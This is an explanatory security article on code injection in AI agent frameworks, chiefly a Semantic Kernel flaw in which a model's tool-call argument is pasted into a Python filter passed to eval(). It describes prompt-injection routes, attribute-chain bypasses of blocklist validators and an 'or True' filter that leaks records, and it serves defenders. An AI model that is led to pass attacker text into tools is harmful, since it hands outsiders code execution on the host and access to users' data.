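# Eval-based code execution in AI agent frameworks: how filter expressions written or shaped by a model become arbitrary code

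## How a language model's output reaches a code evaluator

Eval-based code execution is a security flaw in which a program takes text that an outsider can influence and runs it as code. It is named after Python's built-in eval() function, which evaluates text as a Python expression. The flaw is much older than language models, but it has resurfaced in agent frameworks, the software libraries developers use to connect a language model to tools, data and memory. Some of these frameworks insert a few words of a model's output into a search condition written in Python and pass the condition to eval(). Someone who can influence the model's output may then be able to run their own code on the machine that hosts the agent.

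### Agents, tools and filters

A language model only produces text. An agent framework, such as LangChain, CrewAI or Microsoft's open-source Semantic Kernel, sends the model the user's message, keeps the conversation history and runs functions when the model outputs a request for them. Microsoft, whose security researchers published two flaws in Semantic Kernel in May 2026, likens such frameworks to an operating system for agents. Many applications depend on the same few frameworks, so one mistake in how a framework connects model output to tools can affect every application built on it.

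A developer gives the model a tool by registering a function along with a description of what it does and which arguments it takes. The framework includes that description in the model's input. When the tool fits the user's request, the model replies with a tool call, which is structured output that names the function and fills in its arguments. The framework runs the function and returns the result to the model, which uses it to write an answer.

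One common tool searches a vector store, a database that finds records by similarity of meaning. A separate model converts each record into a long list of numbers (a vector, or embedding), so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The store converts the query the same way and returns the nearest records. A search for "a quiet place by the river" can find a hotel that advertises peaceful rooms above the Seine, though the two texts share almost no words.

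Vector similarity does not reliably enforce exact conditions, so a search for a peaceful riverside hotel in Paris can rank one in Lyon just as highly. The store therefore usually applies a filter expression first, a true-or-false condition on each record such as "city equals Paris", and compares vectors only among the records that pass. Microsoft's *Vector search using Semantic Kernel Vector Store connectors (Preview)* gives two reasons for this order. It leaves fewer vectors to compare, and it can exclude records that the user has no right to see. The store can also filter afterwards, but if the ten nearest hotels are all in Lyon, no results remain. Filtering first is the default in Microsoft's guidance on vector search filters because it favours recall and quality over speed.

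### One request, step by step

To demonstrate the flaw, Microsoft's researchers built a small hotel-finding agent with Semantic Kernel. They loaded hotel records into the framework's in-memory vector store and gave the model one tool, search_hotels, with the city as its argument. A user types "Find hotels in Paris". The model answers with a call to search_hotels in which city is "Paris". The framework now needs a filter, and it makes one by pasting the argument into a template:

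`lambda x: x.city == 'Paris'`

In Python, a lambda is a short function without a name. This one takes a record, x, and returns true if the record's city is Paris. At this point the framework holds the lambda only as text, which it passes to eval(). In the Python documentation's example, eval() evaluates the text 'x+1' to 2 when x is 1. Given the text of the filter, eval() returns a function. The framework runs that function on every record, keeps the hotels for which it returns true, and ranks them by similarity to the query.

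Agent frameworks send string comparisons through eval() partly for developers' convenience. Microsoft's *Semantic Kernel Python Gets a Major Vector Store Upgrade* (2025) describes a release that introduced lambda filters to replace filter objects with method calls such as equal_to("category", "AI"). A lambda is easier to read, and a code editor can complete it and catch errors in it. These benefits apply when a developer types the lambda into a source file, where eval() is unnecessary. The same release let developers create a search function directly on a collection of records and add it to the agent in a line or two. A filter for that function depends on an argument that arrives only when the agent is running.

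Semantic Kernel accepts a filter either as a lambda or as the text of one. For most vector stores, it parses the filter and translates it into the store's query language without running it. According to Microsoft, only the in-memory collection executes the filter directly. This is presumably because it has no separate database engine that would need a translated filter.

### What an apostrophe does

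L'Aquila is a city in central Italy. A user who asks for hotels there sets off exactly the same steps, and the framework builds this text:

`lambda x: x.city == 'L'Aquila'`

A Python string that opens with a single quotation mark ends at the next one, so the apostrophe in L'Aquila closes the string after the L. Python then reads Aquila as code, in this case a variable name, and the last quotation mark opens a second string that never closes. Python raises a syntax error for the whole expression. *bpo-40176*, a change to the interpreter's error messages, introduced the wording "unterminated string literal" for this error.

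The user gets no hotels, and no one is harmed. But the apostrophe in the user's request has caused the six letters after it to be treated as code instead of data. L'Aquila fails only because what follows the apostrophe is not valid Python. An attacker would follow the apostrophe with valid code that also accounts for the leftover quotation mark. That code becomes part of the filter function and runs with all the rights of the agent's process when the framework applies the filter to a record. Security researchers call this arbitrary code execution, or remote code execution when the attacker is on another machine. Microsoft's researchers used a single prompt to start a program on the computer that hosted their hotel finder.

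SQL injection is the same mistake in a database language. A web application pastes a visitor's input into the text of a query, and a quotation mark in the input lets the rest of it run as part of the query. Developers prevent this with parameterised queries. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that these queries stop the database engine from ever interpreting the input as an instruction.

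The Python documentation shows that a backslash before a quotation mark keeps it inside the string, so a framework that wrote the city as `'L\'Aquila'` would find the hotels. Escaping works when the model supplies a value for a fixed slot and the framework escapes every special character, but it doesn't help when the model writes the whole expression. MITRE's *CWE-94* includes such an expression among its known examples of code injection, where a mathematics component in a language-model framework turned a user's input into a Python expression and ran it.

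CWE-94 is the entry for code injection in the Common Weakness Enumeration, MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses. A program has this weakness if it builds code from input that outsiders can influence and fails to neutralise the parts that could change the code's syntax, such as the apostrophe in L'Aquila. A narrower entry, MITRE's *CWE-95*, covers input that reaches a call such as eval(), and lists the weakness as "often prevalent" in AI and machine-learning technology. Its first recommendation is to rewrite the program so that it does not need eval(). OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-26030* (2026) files the Semantic Kernel flaw under the broader CWE-94 and lists its CVSS severity as 10 out of 10.

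In May 2024, DanielRuf (2024) complained in *New GitHub issue #118633 from DanielRuf* that the Python manual's entries for eval() and exec() contained no warning, and pointed to an article about code injection through generative AI. Ruf, Podoprigora and Zijlstra then added a warning that begins "This function executes arbitrary code."

### Checking the text before it runs

A framework that keeps eval() can still examine the filter before running it. Python first parses the text into a syntax tree, in which each operation is a node. For the Paris filter, the top node is the lambda. Below it is a comparison, with a read of the attribute city on the left and the constant 'Paris' on the right. *Green Tree Snakes*, a guide to these trees, explains that a program can inspect them after parsing and before Python compiles the code. The L'Aquila text does not parse, so it produces no tree to inspect.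 The text of a successful attack parses into a tree containing nodes that the template did not have.

Defenders commonly check the syntax tree in one of two ways. A node allowlist accepts an expression only if every node is of a permitted kind, such as a comparison, constant or attribute read. An attribute blocklist rejects any expression that uses certain attribute names, typically the double-underscore names that expose the internals of Python objects. MITRE recommends strict allowlists and warns against relying only on a list of bad inputs, because such a list is likely to miss at least one. The Python documentation's *ast — Abstract Syntax Trees* notes that the grammar may change with each release. Unlike an allowlist, a blocklist accepts new constructs until someone forbids them.

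Even an allowlist can fail if it permits attribute reads too freely. Reading x.city is harmless, but the result is also an object with attributes, and a series of such reads, called an attribute chain, can lead from an ordinary value to other objects in the running program. A bypass is an input that passes a check but still does what the check should prevent.

### Why the model's own words count as untrusted

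The model writes the tool call's argument, but outsiders can influence it because they write much of the model's input. Prompt injection is text placed in that input that changes what the model does. In the direct form, the text comes from the user's own prompt. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, describes this form in *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, part of its list of leading risks for language-model applications. An attack on the hotel finder may take very little trickery, because the model is supposed to copy the city name from the user's message into the tool call.

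An attacker can use indirect prompt injection without access to the agent, by writing something that the agent will later read. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction to approve the application in the text of a CV. In the hotel finder, the equivalent might be a hotel description or web page that tells the assistant to search again, using a "city" that the attacker has spelled out. The user, who has no part in the attack, would at most see an ordinary request go slightly wrong.

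To keep models from passing hostile text along, developers train them to give instructions priority over text in documents, and they also run detectors for suspicious input. David C expects these measures to lower the risk without removing it, because a language model predicts the next token (the next fragment of text) and has no built-in division between data and instructions. Prompts have no equivalent of parameterised queries. This argument is based on how models work, not on measurements, so it doesn't establish how often a given model will pass hostile text along. The rate is unlikely to be zero, though, and that is enough to matter when designing a tool because an attacker can try again.

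Microsoft tells developers to treat any tool parameter that the model can influence as attacker-controlled. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* gives similar advice, "Treat the model as any other user", and its first example is model output passed straight into exec or eval. In code analysis, a source is where outside data enters a program, and a sink is where that data becomes dangerous. In the hotel finder, the source is the user's message or a document, the sink is eval(), and the data passes through the model on its way from one to the other.

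### Tools that are meant to run code

Many agents run code intentionally. A data analysis assistant, for example, may write a short Python program, execute it and report the result. Semantic Kernel's SessionsPythonPlugin supports this by sending the code to an isolated cloud sandbox with its own file system, separate from the machine that hosts the agent. A developer who installs the plugin knows that the model will run code and can plan for malicious code. If a prompt injection makes the sandbox run an attacker's program, the plugin is still working as designed, and the security question is what the sandbox can reach.

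The developer of the hotel finder made no such decision. The tool takes one argument, a city, and neither its name nor its description suggests that it can do anything except look up hotels. David C advises designers to ask what the worst outcome would be if an attacker had direct access to the tools. Here the attacker could run any program the agent's process can run, with access to the same files and passwords. But a careful designer would answer that the attacker could read hotel listings, and would see no reason for a sandbox. An accidental evaluator is hard to guard against because a review of the agent's tools will not reveal it unless somebody also reads the framework's code.

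### Kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence help assess how much this matters in practice. Python's rules are enough to determine whether a particular check has a hole, but not how many frameworks contain the mistake. Case reports prove that someone got from a prompt to running code in a named version under stated conditions, but they reveal little about how often this happens because researchers seldom publish failed attempts. Patch histories show whether a repair held or was bypassed within weeks.

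Code scans and vulnerability records come closer to a count, but they can overcount or undercount. According to MITRE, automated analysis can find "some instances" of code injection. A scan may also flag an eval() call that no outsider can reach, and vulnerability records contain only what somebody reported. Experiments on models measure how often a model copies hostile text into a tool call, but the results apply only to the models and prompts tested, and models change quickly. Alternative designs help establish whether a framework needs an evaluator for its filters. A working filter that never runs text as code proves that it does not, which leaves the question of how much expressive power the developer gives up.

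## What a check on the syntax tree can and cannot guarantee

Whether a check on the syntax tree is enough depends on what the expression could reach while running. In Python it could reach a great deal, because every value has a link to its own class. This expression follows the link:

`'Paris'.__class__.__name__`

The expression `'Paris'.__class__.__name__` reads the class of the string 'Paris', then the name of that class, and evaluates to `'str'`. The result is harmless, and the expression contains only a constant and two attribute reads. But a class is also an object, whose attributes lead to the classes it derives from, and from there to classes that other parts of the program have loaded. Some of these can open files, import modules or start processes. How far such an attribute chain goes depends on what else is in memory.

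### Taking away the built-in functions

Developers often think first of removing the dangerous functions. eval() accepts a dictionary of names that the expression may use, and Python's built-in functions, including open(), come from the dictionary's `__builtins__` entry. Passing an empty dictionary doesn't remove them, because eval() adds the entry if it is missing, as Peksag (2018) explained in *Clarify eval() documentation*. The developer has to supply the entry and leave its contents empty. An expression that mentions open then fails with a name error.

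The chain from 'Paris' to its class still works because it starts from a constant and then reads attributes, and Python looks up neither in the dictionary of names. This was reported to Python's developers in 2020 as a security hole. Heimes (2020), in *security hole in eval()*, replied that there is no guarantee that code run by eval() cannot reach the built-in functions by other means, and that the developers had discussed the matter at length over the previous decade. The manual has stated this explicitly only since March 2026. StanFromIreland (2026), in *Warn that overriding __builtins__ for eval is not a security mechanism*, proposed the new wording because the old description led readers to think they could ignore the general warning above it. One reviewer wanted softer language, since the danger depends on where the input comes from. Ned Batchelder answered that the people who need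 the warning won't understand such subtleties.

### Sandboxes inside the interpreter

Python once shipped two sandboxing modules, rexec and Bastion. They let a trusted program run untrusted code in an environment with few permissions, which the Python documentation's *Restricted Execution* page calls a "padded cell". The developers disabled both modules in Python 2.3 because of "various known and not readily fixable security holes". According to the documentation's *rexec* page, they removed rexec in Python 3.

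Victor Stinner, a core developer of Python, made another attempt in 2010 with pysandbox. It ran untrusted code inside the ordinary interpreter, in a separate set of names, and hid dangerous functions and attributes from that code. In *Python jails*, Stinner (2011) described the policy as an allowlist for built-in functions and a blocklist for object attributes, a mixture that agent frameworks have since come to use in their filters. Stinner (2012) wrote in *Add a frozendict builtin type* that the design was mostly a blocklist, "so any omission would lead to a vulnerability".

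*The pysandbox project is broken* (Stinner, 2013) recounts how someone escaped the sandbox three months after its first release by altering the dictionary of built-in functions. Stinner blocked the usual ways of changing a dictionary, but someone soon found a method the fix had missed. In a 2013 security challenge, contestants found two more holes in less than a day. One exposed file contents through the source lines that Python prints in error messages. The other used the record of an error to reach the trusted code's variables.

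Stinner closed these holes as well and then gave up on the design. The safety of pysandbox depended on the whole interpreter, which has more than 126,000 lines of C in two of its directories alone, and a single bug anywhere in it would be enough for an escape. Each repair had also removed part of the language, and by the end Stinner thought pysandbox impractical for anything more complex than "1+(2*3)". The project page, *pysandbox*, advises users to run Python in a sandbox, "not the opposite!" *The Python Programming Language*, a chapter in Fedora's guide to defensive coding, says that sandboxing untrusted Python code "does not work reliably".

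This is strong evidence against running whole untrusted programs inside the interpreter, but weaker evidence against checking a filter. pysandbox had to let its users define functions, handle errors and work with dictionaries. A condition on hotels needs comparisons, a few constants, and "and", "or" and "not", so it is closer to "1+(2*3)" than to a program.

### Four layers

Defenders can remove what a filter doesn't need in four layers, all of which Microsoft lists in its account of Semantic Kernel's repair.

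The node allowlist rejects whole constructs, however an attacker might use them. The grammar on the Python documentation's *ast* page lists 29 kinds of expression node for Python 3.14. The Paris filter uses five of them: a lambda, a comparison, an attribute read, a name and a constant. A checker that permits only these and "and", "or" and "not" rejects loops and assignments inside expressions, indexing with square brackets and much else. It should permit the lambda only at the top of the tree, since a filter doesn't need nested functions.

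Many filters also need to call a function or two, such as lower(), so that a search for "paris" finds Paris. Once the node allowlist permits calls, it permits all of them, so the function-call allowlist rejects any call whose function name isn't on a short list. But it compares only names. For x.city.lower(), the check can establish that something called lower will run, but not which lower, because that depends on what kind of object x.city is at runtime.

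The restriction on bare names leaves the expression one variable, the lambda's parameter x. References to open, the os module or the framework's own variables fail, so an expression must start from the record or a constant. (A listed standalone function, such as len(), needs an exception, because its name is a bare name too.) The restriction doesn't cover the name after a dot, because Python's syntax tree stores that name as a string inside the attribute node, not as a separate node.

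Parameter names are also text of this sort. RestrictedPython, a library that compiles a safe subset of Python, closed an escape of this type in June 2026. Its name checks had missed one kind of function parameter, so untrusted code could replace one of the library's guard functions by giving a parameter the same name.

The attribute blocklist blocks double-underscore names such as `__class__`, the usual first steps of an attribute chain. But some attributes that expose Python's internals have no leading underscore, including those on the error records that led to one of the escapes from pysandbox. RestrictedPython therefore keeps a separate list of inspection attributes, and its *Contributing* page tells maintainers to revise that list for every new version of Python.

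### The record's own fields

Banning attribute reads would be the simplest repair, but the filter needs reads such as `x.city` to compare anything. In the syntax tree, the harmless `x.city` and the suspicious `x.__class__` are both attribute nodes attached to the name `x`, and they differ only in the text inside the node. A node allowlist checks only the kind of node, so it must accept both or neither. If each record is stored as a dictionary, so that the filter reads `x['city']`, the checker has to check the text in the square brackets instead.

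A node allowlist for filters therefore needs a rule about attribute names. The rule can forbid bad names, or it can permit only the names of the record's fields, and a little set theory shows how far apart these are. Let S₀ be everything an expression has at the start: the record, all literals (constants written out in the text, such as 'Paris' or 100) and the functions on the call allowlist. Let P be the set of operations that the check permits, such as reading the attribute city, comparing two values or calling an allowed function. Applying each operation to everything available, again and again, gives a growing series of sets:

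Sₙ₊₁ = Sₙ ∪ { p(v₁, …, vₖ) : p ∈ P and v₁, …, vₖ ∈ Sₙ }

The union of all these sets is the closure of S₀ under P. It contains every value that an accepted expression of any length could produce on the way to its result. The check counts as safe only if the closure contains no function with outside effects, meaning one that reads or changes anything beyond the values themselves, such as a file, a network connection or a variable of the host program.

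This condition is slightly stricter than necessary, because an expression that can reach a dangerous function but cannot call it does no damage. But Python also calls functions where the text shows no call. The == operator runs a comparison method from the value's class, and reading an attribute can run code that the class defines for it. These hidden functions count as part of the operations in P, so they must also be free of outside effects. A defender who lets a dangerous function into the closure, trusting that nothing will call it, must also rule out every hidden call.

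Suppose each hotel has a name, a city and a price, and the check permits reading these three fields on x, comparing values, and combining results with "and", "or" and "not". S₀ contains the record, strings, numbers and the values True and False. Reading a field gives a string or a number, and a comparison gives True or False. In Python, "and" and "or" return one of the two values they join. S₁ therefore equals S₀, and the closure is S₀ itself. It is infinite, since there are infinitely many strings, but a reviewer can inspect it in a minute because it contains only the record and three kinds of simple value.

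If a blocklist replaces the field rule, P contains every attribute name except the listed ones. S₁ then includes all the methods of strings and numbers, S₂ includes whatever attributes those methods have, and so on through the objects in the program's memory. If the blocklist misses even one chain of attribute reads from the record to a function with outside effects, an attacker can use it. Some of these chains pass through libraries that the application has imported, and the framework's developers cannot know which libraries those will be when they write the list.

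Stinner made a similar objection in 2016, when another developer asked for attempts to break a new restricted mode. The visible part of such a sandbox can look tiny, but Python's string type alone consists of some 20,000 lines of C, as Stinner pointed out in a message that D'Aprano (2016) quotes in *Challenge*. The new mode blocked attributes by replacing the function that reads them and by analysing the syntax tree. Stinner (2016), in *Challenge*, judged that "it's not enough", because code could reach the same attributes in other ways.

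An allowlist of fields can let methods through if it applies to every value. For example, a bookshop's records might have a field called `format`, for hardback or paperback. If the checker accepts that name anywhere, it also accepts `x.title.format`, which reads a method of the title string and brings a function into the closure. The checker should accept a field only when the expression reads it directly from `x`.

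### Five expressions and four layers

The table shows how a checker with all four layers handles five harmless filters. The checker's node allowlist permits lambdas, comparisons, "and", "or" and "not", constants, names, attribute reads and calls. The only function it allows is lower(), the only bare name it allows is x, and its blocklist covers every double-underscore name. Each filter begins with `lambda x:`, which the table omits.

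| Filter | Node allowlist | Call allowlist | Bare names | Attribute blocklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `x.city[0] == 'P'` | rejects | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| `x.city.upper() == 'PARIS'` | accepts | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| `city == 'Paris'` | accepts | accepts | rejects | accepts |
| `x.city.__class__.__name__ == 'str'` | accepts | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| `x.city == 'Paris' or True` | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts |

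Each of the first four filters fails at exactly one layer, so removing any layer would let one of them through. They also show that the check rejects harmless filters, since a developer could reasonably want to search for cities that begin with P or compare text in capitals. The check rejects those filters only because they use a construct or a function that nobody has listed.

The fifth passes everywhere, and it would also pass a checker that replaced the blocklist with an allowlist of fields. For a hotel in Lyon, the comparison is false but the whole condition is still true, so the search returns every hotel in the store. No foreign code runs, and the closure contains only simple values.

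With hotel listings this is a nuisance, but in a filter that also enforces access rights the same two words cause a leak. Suppose the framework puts a condition on the owner and a condition on the city into one text:

`x.owner == 'ana' and x.city == 'Paris' or True`

Python applies "and" before "or", so this expression is true of every record, whoever owns it. The closure condition doesn't prevent this, because it concerns what an expression can do to the rest of the system, not which records it should return.

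A framework that fills a fixed template can apply a stricter check, because the shape of the finished tree is known in advance. The tree should have a single constant in place of the city, and the framework can reject any text whose tree has a different shape. (Python 3.14 added ast.compare(), which compares two trees node by node.) Appending "or True" adds nodes to the tree, so the framework rejects the filter. When the model writes the whole condition, there is no template to compare against, so the developer has to apply the permission rule separately, in code that the model's text never enters.

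### Values that evaluate text themselves

The syntax tree doesn't break down the contents of a string constant, so the checker treats them as plain text. That is safe only if nothing the expression can call treats text as instructions. Python's string method format() does. It fills placeholders in a text, and the Python Security site lists it among dangerous functions because a placeholder can read any attribute of the value that fills it. The syntax tree contains a call to format and a constant, but a rule about attribute nodes doesn't apply to the attribute name inside that constant. RestrictedPython closed this hole in 2023, and in 2024 it closed a related leak through Python's string module.

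Richer objects have more such methods. A data frame, the table object of the pandas library, has one method that applies a function to each row or column and another that evaluates a string as an expression over the table's columns. If a filter's record contains a data frame and the call allowlist includes either name, the expression can use a second evaluator on text the checker has never examined. Blocking double-underscore names in the outer expression does not block them inside the string.

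One remedy is to check values while the expression runs, when the real objects are available. In addition to its compile-time rules, RestrictedPython lets developers supply the function that compiled code uses to read attributes. Checking at runtime is more precise than a rule about names, but it also requires more code that has to be correct. In 2024 the maintainers fixed a possible breakout in the attribute guard that the library provides.

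### Checkers that accept what they do not recognise

Python's ast module includes a class, NodeVisitor, that walks through a syntax tree and calls a method for each kind of node, if the developer has written one. If there is no method for a node, NodeVisitor moves on to the node's children by default. A checker written in the most obvious way, with one method for each dangerous construct, therefore accepts any that its author forgot.

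Methods that do exist can also cause the checker to skip parts of the tree. According to the Python documentation, the walk skips the children of any node that has its own method, unless that method visits them explicitly. If a method for calls only confirms that the function's name is `lower` and then returns, the checker never examines the call's arguments, which could contain anything. Python 3.14 also stopped calling several older methods, including `visit_Str()`, which handled string constants. A checker that used it to inspect strings will stop inspecting them after the upgrade without raising an error.

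RestrictedPython reverses the default by rejecting every node that has no method of its own, so new syntax stays blocked until a maintainer allows it, as its *API overview* explains. The maintainers have not resolved whether to write out a refusal for each forbidden construct or rely on the default rejection. Either way, forgetting something makes the checker too strict, which users will complain about, but they won't complain about a checker that is too lenient until someone exploits it.

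### New versions of Python

Even when a check refuses unknown syntax, maintainers must still decide how to handle the syntax they allow. *Implementing restricted Python in Zope2*, a message sent to Python's developers when RestrictedPython served the Zope web server, describes "a somewhat formal process" that had validated the library for Python 2.4. For version 2.5, a contributor was starting again by listing every change to the syntax tree, the built-in functions and the methods of built-in types, since any of them could matter.

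Maintaining such a check has not become easier. RestrictedPython allowed the three-dot Ellipsis statement in version 4.0, withdrew it a few months later because the security implications were unclear, and allowed it again in May 2026. On the same day, the maintainers let users install a development release with Python 3.15 but warned that nobody had yet done a security audit.

An allowed construct that is safe as documented can still be unsafe if the interpreter has a bug. Python 3.11 added `except*`, a form of error handling, and RestrictedPython permitted it from 2022. According to *CVE-2025-22153 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), a bug in how the interpreter handles `except*` let code bypass the library's restrictions, and the maintainers disallowed it in January 2025. Allowing a smaller part of the language exposes code to fewer interpreter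 bugs. This one is much less of a risk for a filter, because a lambda can contain only an expression and error handling is a statement.

### Exhausting the machine

An expression can also do damage by using up memory or processor time, even when the check allows very little. Python's ast.literal_eval() turns text into simple values and refuses names, calls and most operators. Its documentation used to describe it as safe but now calls that description misleading, because a fairly small input can exhaust memory or crash the process, and some inputs take excessive processor time. The documentation recommends against using it on untrusted data.

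Any check on the syntax tree has to parse the text first, and a sufficiently large or complex string can crash the interpreter before any rule applies. Limiting the length of the text before parsing removes much of this danger, and a filter for hotels seldom needs more than a few hundred characters. If a filter permits powers, a very short expression can make the interpreter try to compute a number with billions of digits, so it is simplest to leave powers out.

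Time limits enforced inside the process can be unreliable. Stinner removed the time limit from pysandbox because it didn't work on long-running functions written in C, and later started to move the untrusted code into a separate process, where the operating system could enforce limits. Attacks that make an expression run too long are still much less serious than arbitrary code execution, because they can stop the agent but don't give the attacker the agent's files or passwords.

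### How small the language has to be

The failures of Python sandboxes don't rule out a sound check on a small enough language. *The pysandbox project is broken* (Coghlan, 2013) quotes Glenn Linderman's suggestion, in a reply to Stinner, that a restricted subset with a validating compiler might still be useful. RestrictedPython takes this approach, and its documentation cites the Ravenscar profile, a restricted form of Ada, as a precedent. The Python Wiki's *Sandboxed Python* page suggests RestrictedPython for untrusted code with a strictly defined function, which describes a filter well.

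Suppose a filter language allows only constants that are strings, numbers or truth values, fields read directly from the record x, comparisons, and "and", "or" and "not". Suppose also that every field contains a plain value of one of these kinds and that reading it runs no other code. Constants and fields are then plain values. Comparing two plain values runs only Python's own comparison code and gives True, False or an error, and applying "and", "or" or "not" to plain values gives another plain value. By induction on the size of the tree, every accepted filter ends in a plain value or an error, and no step produces a function. The proof also requires the checker to reject x anywhere except where the filter reads a field from it.

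A developer can also use the proof to decide what can safely be added to the language. The method lower() turns a string into a string, so the proof still holds if the checker permits it only on fields known to be strings. Lists of constants, for filters such as "city is one of these three", are also safe. The method format() is unsafe because of what its placeholders can read, so a rule that permits all string methods is unsafe too.

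The assumption that fields hold plain values is the easiest to break. A general-purpose framework lets developers define their own record classes, and Python allows a class to attach code to a field or store a data frame in it. The syntax tree doesn't show whether a class does either, so the framework would have to check the type of every field when it loads the records, or convert the fields to plain values before the filter runs.

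eval() adds little when the language is this small. Python's parser has already produced the tree, and a short function can walk it and do the comparisons itself, as the interpreter of a dedicated filter language does.

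## Semantic Kernel's in-memory filter, a case in detail

Until June 2025, the Python version of Semantic Kernel had a filter language of about this size. Developers built filters by calling methods, and the ones shown in Microsoft's *Semantic Kernel Python Vector Store Migration Guide* check whether a field equals a value or whether a list of tags contains one. Microsoft then replaced the methods with lambdas, so a filter that had been a list of conditions could now be any Python expression. The guide lists range queries, complex Boolean logic and custom conditions among the benefits.

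### A default function that writes code

Microsoft merged the redesign on 19 June 2025, mainly to align the Python vector stores with the framework's .NET version, and announced it as release 1.34 five days later (Microsoft, 2025). Developers could now create a search tool directly from a collection, so the framework itself had to convert the arguments of the model's tool call into a filter.

The function that builds the filter goes through the tool's parameters, skipping those that control the search as a whole, such as the query text and the number of results. For every other parameter, it writes the text of a lambda that compares the record's field of the same name with the value the model supplied. If the model left the argument out, the function uses the developer's default value, if there is one. It adds the new filter to any the developer has already set, and a record has to pass them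 all.

Every filter written this way is an equality test, which the old methods could already express, so the function gained nothing from the wider language. It presumably produced text because the rest of the new design worked with lambdas. Stores that translate filters handle the text the same way whether a developer typed it or a function generated it. But the same text also went to the in-memory collection, which executes it.

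### Which agents were exposed

According to Microsoft, the attacker must be able to influence the agent's input, and the agent must have a search tool that uses the in-memory store in its default configuration.

The framework's source code suggests that only some search tools built on the in-memory store were open to attack, although the phrase "default configuration" suggests that all of them were. A tool that a developer creates without further settings takes only the query, the number of results and the number to skip. The default function ignores all three, so no filter text comes from the model. A tool becomes exposed when the developer adds a parameter such as city and lets the framework build the filter.

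| Search tool | Do the model's words enter a filter? | Does the filter run as Python? |
|---|---|---|
| In-memory store, standard arguments only | No | Only if the developer wrote one |
| In-memory store, city argument added | Yes | Yes |
| In-memory store, city argument added, developer's own filter function | Depends on that function | Yes, if it returns a filter |
| Another vector store, city argument added | Yes | No, the framework translates it |

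The second row is the vulnerable case. It covers only some uses of the in-memory store, but it is an ordinary setup, since anyone who wants a hotel finder to filter by city will add a city argument. Microsoft's source code comments explain that the default function adds "equal to" filters, but not that these filters are text and that one of the stores executes them.

Who could attack the agent depends on how people reach it. On a public booking site, anyone who can type into the chat window could try. An assistant that runs on its user's own computer is a less obvious target, because the user gains nothing by attacking it and an outsider would have to plant malicious text in something the agent reads.

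### One prompt and a calculator

The hotel finder that Microsoft's researchers built meets both conditions. Acting as the agent's user, they prompted it to call search_hotels with a "city" they had prepared. The locally run model made the call, the framework pasted the argument into its template, and the Windows calculator opened on the host. Security researchers often use the calculator for such demonstrations because it is harmless and easy to see. Microsoft stresses that the attack needed no browser exploit, malicious attachment or memory corruption.

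A single success proves more about the framework than about the model. The framework handles a given city deterministically, so a string that opens the calculator once will open it on every run of the same version under the same conditions. One success therefore shows that a path from a tool argument to the host exists, and others can check this because the framework's code is public.

Whether a model copies a hostile string into a tool call depends on the model, the prompt and chance. Microsoft reports that one prompt worked but gives no success rate. The researchers also built the agent themselves, gave it a tool suited to the attack, and prompted it directly. Their test doesn't measure how an agent with longer instructions and several tools would respond, or whether the same text would work if it were placed in a hotel description.

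### The validator and why it failed

The framework's developers had foreseen that a filter might contain hostile code. The original validator parsed the filter and rejected anything that was not a lambda, which excluded import statements and class definitions. It then searched the syntax tree for forbidden names, such as eval, exec and open. If it found none, the framework evaluated the filter with Python's built-in functions removed. Microsoft calls this approach "solid in theory" but considers blocklists fragile in a language as flexible as Python, and gives four reasons why the validator let the researchers' text through.

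The blocklist omitted several attributes that the text used, including one that loads modules and one that runs system commands.

The lambda rule did not help either, because the hostile code was inside a lambda. The framework's own template supplies the words "lambda x:", so the rule did little to restrict text injected through the city argument. It was better suited to catching a developer who passed a whole script as a filter.

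Removing the built-in functions made no difference, because the text used an attribute chain that started from an ordinary value.

Finally, the validator checked only names and attribute reads, not square brackets. The researchers did not need this gap. Microsoft slightly overstates it by describing it as another way to reach a forbidden attribute. In ordinary Python, square brackets look up entries in a list or dictionary and do not read attributes, so the gap matters when a dictionary holds a dangerous object under a forbidden name. It also shows that the validator accepted any syntax its developers had not thought about.

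The blocklist was therefore the only real obstacle, and the safety of the host rested on a list of names being complete.

Microsoft treats pasting the city into the template and the weak validator as separate issues, and a developer could have fixed either one alone. Escaping the city would have stopped the researchers' text but left the weak validator in place for filters that arrive as finished strings. A sound validator alone would have protected the host, but searches for L'Aquila would still have failed because of the apostrophe, and an injected "or True" would still have worked. Microsoft has since rebuilt the validator around a node allowlist.

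### Disclosure, and two scores for one flaw

The researchers reported the flaw to the Microsoft Security Response Center. GitHub, which hosts the framework's code, reserved the CVE number on 9 February 2026. Microsoft released the fixed version, 1.39.4, on 10 February, and the public advisory followed on 19 February. The researchers published their account on 7 May.

The official CVE record, MITRE's *Microsoft Semantic Kernel InMemoryVectorStore filter functionality vulnerable to remote code execution* (2026), lists a severity of 10. The company's own entry of 10 March, Microsoft's *GitHub* (2026), lists 9.9. Yet both give identical answers to the questions from which a CVSS score is calculated. The attacker works over the network, the attack is not complex, it takes low privileges and no action by another user, its effects reach beyond the vulnerable component, and the damage to confidentiality,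 integrity and availability is high. Version 3.1 of CVSS turns such answers into two numbers and combines them. For a flaw whose effects spread beyond the vulnerable component, the formula is:

score = min(1.08 × (impact + exploitability), 10), rounded up to one decimal

Here the impact is about 6.05 and the exploitability about 3.11, which gives 9.89, or 9.9 after rounding. The score of 10 therefore does not follow from the answers listed next to it. It would be right if the attacker needed no privileges, because the exploitability would then rise to about 3.89 and the result would exceed the cap of 10.

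Microsoft is not consistent on that point either. In one answer in its entry, it says that any authenticated attacker could trigger the flaw, and in another that the attacker would not need to sign in. Either can be true, depending on whether an application lets people use its agent without signing in. A difference of a tenth of a point should not change anyone's priorities, but Microsoft's separate severity label might, since the company rated the flaw "Important", one level below its highest.

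A more important difference is the route of the attack. Microsoft's March entry describes an application that lets its users submit filter strings, for example as search options. Neither the entry nor the description in the CVE record mentions a language model. A careful team could have read both in March, noted that its hotel finder accepts no filter strings from anyone, and decided that the upgrade could wait. The May post then described exactly such a hotel finder. Teams that upgrade whenever an advisory lists a version number were safe in any case, but teams that first assess whether a flaw applies to them had a description that left out the route through the model.

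The version range, by contrast, is too broad. The record marks every version before 1.39.4 as affected, but the function that pastes tool arguments into a filter was only added in the June 2025 redesign. An agent on an older release may have had other problems with filters, but it could not be attacked this way.

### The model's part in it

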